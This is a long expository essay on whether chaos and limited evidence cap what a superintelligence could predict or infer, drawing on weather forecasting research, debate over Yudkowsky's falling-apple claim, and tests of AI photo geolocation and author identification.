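Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the player placed the ball to within the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ m, the error after 12 bounces would be $5^{12}\times10^{-10}$ m, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the middle could miss it completely.

A real machine would be harder to predict, because most of the assumptions favour the forecaster. The board has no friction or slope, the disks are perfect circles, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player also launches the ball at exactly the intended velocity, so the only error is in its position.

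The assumption that nobody can measure more finely than atomic precision is less secure. Heninger bases it on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more precisely we fix an object's position, the less certain its momentum becomes. But for something as heavy as a pinball, the principle allows much greater precision. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second gives about 22 predictable bounces instead of 12. Atomic precision still seems a sensible practical limit, because the ball and the disks are made of atoms that jostle with heat. The number of predictable bounces isn't very sensitive to this choice, since the ten extra bounces would require more than ten million times the precision.

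By the same formula, a player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would be unable to predict the ball's path after about three bounces. Heninger suggests that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict the eighth bounce better than we can. So there is some room to improve on human performance even here, but the improvement would come from better equipment.

### The argument for a ceiling

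Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. Besides measurement errors, they point to theories tested only under some conditions, computer rounding errors, outside forces the forecaster has ignored, and the effects of heat and quantum mechanics at small scales. A superintelligence could reduce some of these errors, but chaos would magnify the rest. They conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, because it is hard to benefit from clever planning when you cannot predict its results.

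In 2016, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence similarly concluded that our limited foresight "places a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions" (quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, 2016).

Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about people. They cite evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can behave chaotically, although all can also behave regularly. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether atomic-scale disturbances can grow until they change what someone does. A more regular process might damp them first. Heninger and Johnson think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and "plausible" that some human abilities depend on this amplification.

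If this is right, a superintelligence might find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Copying a brain in software might also be harder. Engineers would want to replace each neuron with a simple model, but if the neuron itself is chaotic, the model may leave out details that matter, and they would have to simulate the neuron's proteins or even its atoms.

These consequences seem weaker than the argument about pinball. Advertisers and fraudsters manipulate people without predicting their exact thoughts. A software brain could be as capable as the original without having the same thoughts on the same day. If brains need something unpredictable to work, a random number generator could presumably supply it.

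Tiny accidents can change history even if neurons are perfectly regular. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who imagine that Mao, Stalin and Hitler had each been conceived as a girl. History after 1900 would almost certainly have taken another course, and nobody could plausibly have foreseen which one.

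### What a planner can do anyway

Averages often remain predictable when individual events do not. We can't predict today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but we know that July will probably be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems, and they expect that a superintelligence might predict the statistics better than we can. They add, however, that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Some patterns persist even in those systems, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies, and a superintelligence might find patterns that we have missed.

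A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. People deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by building roofs. Similarly, Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the board. A superintelligent adviser might give us far better plans of this kind than we could make ourselves.

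Someone who can keep observing and adjusting a chaotic system needs much less foresight. A player allowed to nudge the ball slightly after each bounce would only have to predict the next bounce. Chaos can even make control easier, since small nudges have large effects. But this kind of control needs constant new measurements, so it would not help the woman in the sealed room. It also fails once the player loses contact with the ball, and it may fail if other people are nudging the ball too.

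Critics also object that Heninger and Johnson combine two separate claims. It is easy to accept that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but we can infer little from this about how far an AI could surpass humans in general. An AI that could do the work of a million excellent engineers would be far more capable than any person, even if it couldn't forecast next month's weather. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly argues that the existence of limits to prediction does not mean that humans are close to them.

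The objection is fair, and Heninger and Johnson grant much of it. Their argument is strongest as a method for testing claims that a superintelligence could foresee a particular event. We can ask how fast errors grow in the system concerned and how precisely anyone can measure that system. Researchers have been estimating both for the weather since the 1960s, but we have no good answers for most human affairs.

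### Lorenz and the two-week limit

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz did the most to establish that weather forecasts have a limit. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) describes one of his methods, which also separates reasoning error from error that even a perfect model could not avoid. Lorenz used forecasts that the European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts had made for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. The centre had forecast each day's weather ten times, from ten days ahead down to one.

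Two forecasts for the same day came from the same model but started from slightly different states, so the speed at which they drifted apart showed how quickly errors would grow if the model were a perfect copy of the atmosphere. The forecasts drifted away from the actual weather roughly twice as fast, because the model's own faults added to the error. So forecasters in 1982 had plenty of room to improve by reasoning better. Lorenz estimated that they could eventually make ten-day forecasts as good as their seven-day ones.

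He also measured how growth slows. Exponential growth can't continue forever, because two forecasts that have lost all resemblance cannot get any further apart. Lorenz described the error $E$ by

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=aE-bE^2$$

in which the first term produces exponential growth while $E$ is small and the second eventually stops it. His best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. Earlier models had given longer times, including five days in 1966 and three days in 1969. This trend worried Lorenz, because it suggested that each more realistic model might bring the estimated ceiling down.

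Lorenz explained that halving the errors of measurement would add less than three days to a forecast, even with a doubling time of three days. Weather models leave out thunderstorms, gusts and other small features, whose errors may double in hours or minutes. No network of instruments could track all of these across the globe. He estimated that even if forecasters measured the large weather systems perfectly, uncertainty about the small features would spread to the large systems and, within a day or so, produce errors there comparable to those from poor observations.

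This limit is stricter than the one in the pinball game, where each additional digit of precision adds the same extra time, so a forecaster with enough digits could see as far ahead as she liked. If smaller errors grow faster, each improvement adds less time than the one before. For example, if the first tenfold improvement added five days, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, and the gains kept halving, the total gain would never exceed ten days. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposes that such a system may obey deterministic laws and still be "observationally indistinguishable" from one that does not.

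Researchers still disagree about how well this theory describes the real atmosphere. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that the main objection is that Lorenz's equations describe a two-dimensional fluid, while the results he emphasized assume a different kind of turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were in the largest weather patterns. They suggest that these errors may often be what limits a forecast, in which case better measurements of the large patterns would still help.

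Recent estimates of the limit are still about two weeks for ordinary weather outside the tropics. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two modern global models and found that cutting starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days. Heninger and Johnson put the present limit at about 10 days, so that improvement would add about five. Kerry Emanuel, who co-wrote the study, says in Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* that the horizon is "around two weeks".

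The limit is different for other quantities, such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a huge pattern of cloud and rain that moves slowly around the tropics. According to *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026), one model can potentially predict it about 40 days ahead and a simpler one about 20. Each figure assumes that its model is perfect, and the difference between them shows how much an estimated limit can depend on the model used.

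### What machine learning has changed

Machine-learning weather models have provided a new test since about 2022. They learn how the atmosphere usually changes from one moment to the next by training on about 40 years of past weather, and they use no equations of physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The machine-learning models still do badly on extreme weather unlike anything in their training data.

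Neural networks have succeeded at forecasting the weather, though Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone. One estimate put the requirement at about $10^{30}$ years of records. Such estimates assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what came next, so the limit applied only to that method. Neural networks instead learn general rules from days that are only partly alike, and can apply what happened in one region to another. Those who expect a lot from superintelligence can fairly cite this case, because better reasoning made up for an enormous shortage of data.

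But the new methods have not extended the forecast horizon much. Meteorologists usually count a forecast as skilful while its predicted departures from the seasonal average correlate with the actual departures at 0.6 or higher. By this standard, the model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on real weather was skilful for 9.1 days, and the well-known Pangu-Weather model for 9.3.

These models also seem to lack the very fast growth of small errors that Lorenz described. They are still chaotic, but in these models tiny disturbances grow no faster than larger ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found a similar weakness in four models whose probabilistic forecasts were nevertheless skilful.

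Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models forecast well partly because their data leave out the small features. They tested this idea on a simplified system, invented by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on infrequent readings of the slow variables predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the complete data, which also learned the fast growth of errors. With Pangu-Weather, using the version that moves forward an hour at a time reduced skill from 9.3 days to 2.0. That result is weaker evidence, because hourly steps also create 24 times as many opportunities for error.

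A forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail and learning its average effect. This is an improvement in reasoning, and a superintelligence might find more like it. But learning the average effect doesn't recover the detail, and the forecasts still fail after about nine days.

### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) posed a stronger challenge to the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They reduced the ten-day error of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, by an average of 86% by changing only the starting state. If a forecaster could do this every morning, forecasts would stay useful for almost a month.

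They used the known outcome to correct each forecast's starting state. They began with the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state at some moment in 2020 and ran GraphCast forward two days. Then they compared the forecast with a reconstruction of the actual weather, calculated how each number in the starting state should change to bring the forecast closer, and adjusted it slightly. They repeated this many times, then extended the forecast three days at a time, up to 14 days, making further adjustments at each length. For a smaller set of 61 forecasts, they went up to 32 days. Those forecasts were as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones were at 5, and remained skilful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

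The adjustment therefore used up to a month of later observations. This is like letting the woman in the sealed room read all the newspapers from the campaign and then asking what she should have believed on the day the door closed. Vonich and Hakim claim only to have shown that such starting states exist, and say that nobody yet knows how to find them in real time.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from information that no one had at the time. A cleverer analysis of each day's observations might have found some of the corrections, since they were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the starting state. But most of each correction had little in common with the corrections a few days later. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, which requires no knowledge of what happened after any particular day, the error fell by only 1–2% over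 30 days.

Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. The same adjusted starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21% at best, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. A more accurate picture of the atmosphere should have helped both models more equally.

The result could still matter for the theoretical limit. If small-scale errors made forecasts beyond two weeks impossible, no starting state should have matched the real weather for a month. Vonich and Hakim took their success as a sign that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for at least 30 days. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened this reading. They left the starting state alone and adjusted the model to fit each stretch of weather, which reduced the error over ten days by 76%,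 compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Changing just 1,536 of the model's roughly 37 million parameters cut the error on day ten by 71%.

Even with so little to adjust, a close fit to the known outcome evidently does not require a correct account of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say the result makes them less sure of the longer limit, because they cannot separate real corrections from fitting to one particular stretch of weather.

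The researchers also tried to isolate the part of the correction that reflected the actual atmosphere, by accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14%. Even these smaller corrections relied on weather data from the following ten days.

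## The falling apple: how much could be inferred from three video frames

Weather forecasters know the laws of the atmosphere fairly well but struggle to measure its present state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, considered instead a mind that has a clear picture in front of it but knows no physics. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is probably the best-known argument that a great intelligence could learn an enormous amount from very little evidence.

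The story takes place in a world where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand could have been an Einstein. One night, stars all over the sky begin to brighten or dim, timed so that one change reaches Earth every second. If brightening counts as 1 and dimming as 0, the stars transmit 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half, and then stop.

Nobody on Earth knows what the bits mean, so people look for regularities. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits are much alike, and so are groups 512 places apart, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide and 256 cells high, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two explanations remain. The grid may be a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes according to a simple rule. The scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows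 and check how well their theories predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit data already seen.

Ten years later, a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the leading automata predict. A third grid shows how the movement is changing, which forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expected.

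Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. It might even guess general relativity from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

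He chose three frames because two show how far the apple has moved, and a third shows whether it is speeding up. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple moves about 1.1 cm further in each interval than in the one before, a difference a webcam can easily detect.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky agreed that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He wrote that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A very surprising bit can eliminate more, but such bits are rare. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. A bit provides no information about a quantity if the two are completely uncorrelated across all the worlds the observer considers probable.

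He argued that this limit is far above what people achieve. A supernova's power is also limited, he pointed out, but a flame-resistant suit won't protect you from one. He identified the limit with Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, and placed it far above anything his fictional civilisation managed. He also doubted that a superintelligence would get close to the limit, and said he would bet money on this, though not at extreme odds. He was therefore claiming that reasoning much better than ours is possible, which could be true even if no machine ever achieved most of the possible improvement.

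### Counting bits against hypotheses

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis against its rivals. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky explains this with a lottery that has 131,115,985 possible tickets. Suppose a box always beeps for the winning ticket but for only a quarter of the losing ones. A beep multiplies a ticket's odds by four, so it provides 2 bits of evidence. If 14 such boxes beep for the same ticket, they provide 28 bits, and the ticket's chance of winning is about two in three.

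Suppose there are a trillion equally likely theories of physics and one of them is true. Since $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion, 40 bits of evidence give the true theory roughly even odds against all the others combined, and 47 bits raise its probability above 99%. Each grid in the story has about 100,000 times as many bits as the 40 needed for even odds. An uncompressed frame from an ordinary webcam, 1,280 by 720 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, has about 22 million bits. If every bit helped distinguish the true theory from the others, three frames would be far more than enough to identify it.

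Most of them don't count, however. Yudkowsky warns in the same essay that bits of evidence are "not like bits on a hard drive". A stored bit favours one theory over another only if the theories give it different probabilities. For theories $A$ and $B$ and a set of frames $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

Let $A$ be general relativity and $B$ the rule that objects speed up downwards at a constant rate. Suppose that $A$ takes 1,000 more bits to write down, so that a preference for simplicity makes it $2^{1000}$ times less likely at the start. To become as likely as $B$, it must predict the frames 1,000 bits better. But nearly all of the 22 million bits in a frame describe the colour of the apple, the lighting and the background, and neither theory helps much in predicting those. Their predictions of the apple's movement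 differ by less than any webcam can measure. The last fraction in the equation therefore stays close to 1, and general relativity remains about $2^{1000}$ times less likely.

In this calculation, $A$ and $B$ are theories of falling objects only. A theory that also explained why there are apples and light could gain many more bits, and some of Yudkowsky's defenders have relied on this possibility.

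### What a webcam cannot see

The most detailed criticism of the claim comes from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. He grants that the superintelligence can do any mathematics it needs and can somehow work out how to read the image file. He also thinks it could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly, for example, details near its centre shift further than those near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this, the superintelligence could guess that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object.

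After that, he argues, the returns diminish quickly because the frames mostly repeat one another. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds almost nothing. A better camera doesn't help if it records nothing relevant, so a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is no more informative than one taken the same way with a toy camera.

Many other explanations fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might respond to an unseen property like electric charge, or they might speed up unless something stops them. The camera might also be aboard an accelerating spaceship, though this is an awkward example for titotal, since Einstein took the similarity between gravity and acceleration as a clue to general relativity. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the superintelligence would have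 to suppose that something about $10^{25}$ times heavier than the apple lies out of view. Some readers replied that any intelligent observer would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, and would soon think of planets once it had thought of attraction. It probably would consider a hidden planet, but it would have no reason from the frames alone to prefer that explanation to a force from the ground.

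Could the superintelligence see masses attracting each other directly? titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law the force between them is

$$F=\frac{Gm^2}{r^2}=\frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times0.1^2}{0.5^2}\approx2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{N}$$

Dividing the force by the mass gives an acceleration of about $2.7\times10^{-11}$ m/s², so each apple would move a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's acceleration is less than a tenth of this, apparently because he did not divide by the mass. For the same reason, he says the apples would take five days to collide in empty space, instead of about 30 hours.

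titotal's conclusion still holds after the correction. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the apples move about a millionth of a pixel. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 N, which is several billion times stronger than the attraction between the apples. Newton's law predicts that two apples falling side by side will not visibly approach each other, so he goes slightly too far when he says that they are evidence against Newton's theory. Their behaviour does count against theories in which ordinary objects attract each other strongly.

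The form of Newton's law is just as hard to infer. One reader argued that a force which weakens with the square of the distance is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreading out from a point thins at that rate. titotal accepted that this was worth considering, but asked what in the frames would show that gravity varies with distance at all. A rough calculation supports this objection. Gravity gets slightly stronger as an apple falls closer to the centre of the Earth, but over a one-metre fall the apple moves only about 50 nanometres further than it would under constant gravity, which is a tenth of the wavelength of visible light.

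Physicists have detected such small effects by building equipment that screens out other influences. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s with a delicate balance, a ball of about 160 kg and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Physicists needed telescopes to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's, because the two theories' predictions for Mercury's orbit differ by only about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal writes that a superintelligence could design experiments like these far faster than people did, but would still need someone to carry them out.

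### Listing a hypothesis and believing it

titotal was arguing against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. He took the passage to mean that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames of the apple, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of the apple and a frame of grass. Yudkowsky had written only that general relativity would be under consideration. titotal was aware of the weaker reading but didn't think it mattered much. A monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations too, he observed, and nobody would say that it had deduced them.

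Solomonoff's ideal reasoner gives some probability to general relativity before it has seen anything, so the apple would be irrelevant to whether it considers the theory. The claim is interesting only if the frames help pick out general relativity from other theories. Yudkowsky himself argued in an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, that simply focusing on the right answer among 100 million possibilities requires about 27 bits of evidence, even if the thinker calls it a hunch. On this argument, Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first wrote them down, and probably enough to be nearly certain of them.

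A commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* objects that most theorists who feel certain are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Luck can explain how one person among many is right, but it would not help a single machine decide which of its own guesses to trust.

Evidence can also narrow a list of theories without giving a machine reason to believe any one of them. Suppose that three frames provide 20 bits of relevant evidence about our trillion theories. About a million would survive. No human could work with a million theories of physics, but a machine might. General relativity could be one of them, and would then have a probability of one in a million. The shortlist would be useful because the machine could work out which experiments would distinguish between the remaining theories, and another 20 well-chosen bits would leave only one or two. But until someone performed those experiments,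 the machine would have no reason to prefer general relativity to the others.

Most of the dispute about the apple concerns the difference between thinking of a theory and having enough evidence to be confident in it. titotal's arguments show that three frames cannot justify much confidence in general relativity, but they do little to refute the idea that a vast intellect would have thought of it. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders seem content with that. One reader argued at length that general relativity might be a natural first guess, but refused to defend the claim about three frames and conceded that it might be an overstatement.

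### Would general relativity stand out?

People still disagree about how highly general relativity would rank among the theories that fit. The same reader pointed out that the inverse-square law is about equally compatible with Newton and with Einstein, so a preference for Newton must come from something other than the data. People find Newton's theory simpler, but that may be because they learn it first. Einstein's equation takes one short line in the language of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might find that language as easy as we find ordinary geometry.

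titotal replied that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory and would just write in a constant downward force. The reader answered that this confuses the theory that is easiest to compute with the theory that is simplest to state, and the answer is right about Solomonoff's method, which ignores the time a program takes. They ended up fairly close together. Both accepted that general relativity looks natural to someone who already has strong evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space, time and light. Einstein had that evidence from experiments on light and electromagnetism, but a mind with three pictures of an apple does not.

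Other readers thought the pictures might contain this evidence, because they are full of information about light. Shadows show where the light comes from, water droplets bend it, and the faint coloured fringes left by lenses show that different colours bend by different amounts. A superintelligence might work from these clues to the laws of electromagnetism and then to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam reduces all the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. An observer who doesn't know what the colour filters do cannot reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers, and the most helpful details, such as the dark lines that atoms leave in sunlight, are much too fine for an ordinary camera to record.

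A bolder argument starts from the existence of the apple. In a world governed only by Newton's laws, there might be no stable atoms, no chemistry and no sunlight, and therefore no apples. A mind that could simulate every simple universe could check which ones ever produce fruit, grass and someone with a webcam. In his essay, titotal anticipated this argument. He opened with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed near the end that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Some readers objected that someone had to make those pictures, and that the existence of computer artists is itself a strong clue about physics.

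That reply has some force for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. It seems much weaker for any machine that people could build, because simulating universes in enough detail to learn whether they grow apples would take an unimaginable amount of computation. One reader asked titotal which kind of reasoner he meant.

Even for the ideal reasoner, the outcome is unclear. To predict pixels, a hypothesis must describe not only the laws of nature but also a camera, what the camera does to light, and the apple on a planet that it is pointing at. Two commenters offered guesses about the length of such a hypothesis, but neither did the calculation. One thought that everything besides the laws would need a much longer description than the laws, and that the ideal reasoner might therefore accept more complicated laws if they made the rest shorter. The other guessed that the laws would fit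 in less than a kilobyte and the rest in about a megabyte, so a short video could be enough.

Yudkowsky's fictional scientists also had a great advantage over a newborn mind with a webcam, because they had experience of their own world, along with its physics, mathematics and computers. When the grids arrived, they could vary familiar laws until something fitted. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection, writing that mathematicians who had never seen a solid object would still have invented vector spaces and projections. This is plausible for geometry. But the scientists later also work out how the aliens probably evolved and how to manipulate them, and for that they rely on what they know about evolution and minds on Earth.

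### Decoding a file with no label

In late June 2022 a member of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, began a small test of the story. *Contest* gave readers an unlabelled computer file, supposedly from aliens, and about two weeks to find the process that had produced it, but they found it in two days.

Working together, they found that the file made sense as 2,095 numbers in a standard format, all between about −4 and 4. Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. One reader then found the whole rule for generating the list. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and the rule takes two neighbouring numbers, $x$ and $y$, beginning with the first two. If neither is larger than 2 in size, it adds $xy+1$, $x-y$ and $y-x$ to the end of the list and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds $x/2$ and moves on one place. A program of about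 a dozen lines reproduced all 134,080 bits.

The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but also called the puzzle a little too easy in *Alien Message Contest Solution*. The numbers were in a format that every programmer can look up, and the file recorded everything that happened in its tiny world, whereas a webcam records only a few measurements of a much larger world. A harder *Challenge* followed, with a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author wanted to show how hard it is for people to recover even fairly simple programs, and would have been "shocked" if anyone had succeeded. Even when a simple explanation exists, it may be very hard to find, as with an encrypted message.

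Finding the pattern in a file may also fail to show what the data describe. In an earlier discussion that helped inspire the contest, a sceptic described a recording from a machine's sensors. A clever reader might discover that every fourth byte begins a new number and that the numbers change slowly, but could not tell whether they were pressures in kilopascals or pounds per square inch, or whether the readings alternated between two sensors. Engineers who decode such files usually have the software that writes them, so they can change one setting and see which bytes change. They succeed by experimenting, which the mind with the webcam cannot do.

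### Photographs of nowhere in particular

AI systems now provide a real example of inferring a lot from a picture. In 2025 people noticed that OpenAI's model o3 was remarkably good at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where in the world a street scene is. The blogger Scott Alexander described his own test of the model in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on Astral Codex Ten. He took one picture from Google Street View and the rest from his own old photographs, which were not online. He copied screenshots of the pictures to remove hidden location data, flipped them left to right, and used a long prompt that another user had written to improve the model's guesses.

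| What the picture showed | Where it was | o3's guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a spot about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| A student's room, around 2005 | Northern California | A large American public university, 2000–2007 |
| A close-up of a lawn | Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
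| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| A suburban house | Michigan | Minnesota |

The Nepal guess is the most striking. If every patch of the Earth's land were equally likely, naming a place to within 8 km would take about 20 bits of information, and o3 did it from a picture of some stones and a flag that has no meaning outside a small group of friends. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that ordinary data contain far more than most people notice. One reader thought the model had made an educated guess from the flag, since people who plant flags in the Himalayas tend to do it near Everest. Alexander doubted this, because the model's notes included a discussion of the particular trail. But where people take such pictures is useful evidence too, and the model may well have used it.

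The model first ranked the Mekong low in its guesses about the river, on the grounds that upstream dams now trap silt and have turned the lower river from brown to blue-green. When Alexander added that the photograph was from 2008, the model moved the Mekong to first place, although it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the correct one. It could use the date only because it had already learned about the dams.

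Readers who repeated the experiment had mixed results, which Alexander collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tried ten photographs, and the model placed four within about 3 km, including a resort in Costa Rica and a valley in Jerusalem, but it placed a photograph of central Illinois in Japan, an error of 10,500 km. Others reported that it placed a Kyrgyz mountainside in Colorado and was often wrong by thousands of kilometres on photographs from Siberia. The model did best at places that tourists photograph, as we would expect if it depends heavily on having seen similar pictures.

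Human experts are about as good. In a five-round match that Willison (2025) reported, o3 narrowly beat a strong GeoGuessr player on points, though the player guessed better in three of the rounds. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 500 scenes and three of the world's best players, including the reigning world champion. The players named the right country 90%, 97% and 97% of the time. The best models scored 91% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 90% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 88% (GPT-5). The comparison is not exact, because the players' percentages seem to come from 150 of the scenes, and the models are from 2025. *Where on Earth?* (2025) found that the best models were still less precise than people at finer detail than the country. For naming the country, the players may be close to the 100% ceiling.

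The models were much worse than the experts at explaining their answers. Talreja and colleagues scored each explanation by how well it matched a champion's. The champions' explanations averaged 57 out of 100 when compared with each other, while the best model reached 44. Models often picked an answer and then justified it with details that didn't indicate a particular place or weren't in the picture. This suggests that they recognise places more than they deduce them, although people can't always explain how they recognise a face either.

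A system can locate photographs very well without anything that resembles reasoning. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses no language model. It compares a new picture with a large store of photographs whose locations it knows, and the paper reports the best results so far on standard tests. In 500 trials that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025, one of OpenAI's models came first, but Google Lens, an image-search tool, beat most of the other language models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

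### Naming the author of an anonymous paper

Machines have a clearer lead over people at identifying authors. Scientific journals often hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputations won't affect their judgement. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports a test in which researchers and language models saw the same small amount of text from a paper and the same list of people who might have written it. The researchers picked the right author 11% of the time and the language models 42%. The text evidently contained signs that distinguished its author from other specialists in closely related fields, and expert readers missed them.

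Here titotal's critics can point to a large gap between human performance and what the evidence allows. But the list of candidates already supplied some of the information, since picking one author out of a million takes about 20 bits and picking one out of 16 takes only 4. The text also helps only a reader who knows how the candidates write or what they study. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model's judgement with statistics about style to identify who wrote news articles. The system was particularly accurate when it also had a database.

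The mind in Yudkowsky's story has no such store of knowledge. This matters because, as Yudkowsky concedes, a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with across the worlds that the observer considers probable. A stone's colour is evidence about its location to someone who has learned what Himalayan rock looks like, but not to a mind that has never heard of Nepal. An AI trained on much of the internet knows far more than that mind, so we can conclude little from titotal's argument about how much such a system could infer from a photograph.

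Photographs and manuscripts are also easier than forecasts in one respect, because the events that produced them have already left traces for a good enough reader to find. The camera had already been in Nepal when o3 saw the picture, and the author had already written the paper. An accident that will decide next year's election may not have left any traces yet.

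## Discoveries made ahead of observation, and models trained on old texts

Astronomers had evidence of Neptune before they knew the planet existed, because its gravity kept pulling Uranus off the path they had calculated. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used these deviations to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune on the first night they looked. In 1859 he applied the same reasoning to Mercury and wrongly inferred another planet.

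### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star. No calculated orbit would fit both the old observations and the new ones. By 1832 Uranus was about half an arcminute (about a sixtieth of the full Moon's width) from its calculated position, and the gap was soon growing fast, according to *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (2024).

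*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes the explanations astronomers considered for Uranus's unexpected motion. Careless old observations could not fully explain it, because new ones soon stopped matching the predicted orbit too. A single collision with a comet could not explain an orbit that kept changing, and neither a large moon nor a resisting substance in space fit the observations. The remaining possibilities were that gravity works differently so far from the Sun or that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravity, so he settled on the planet.

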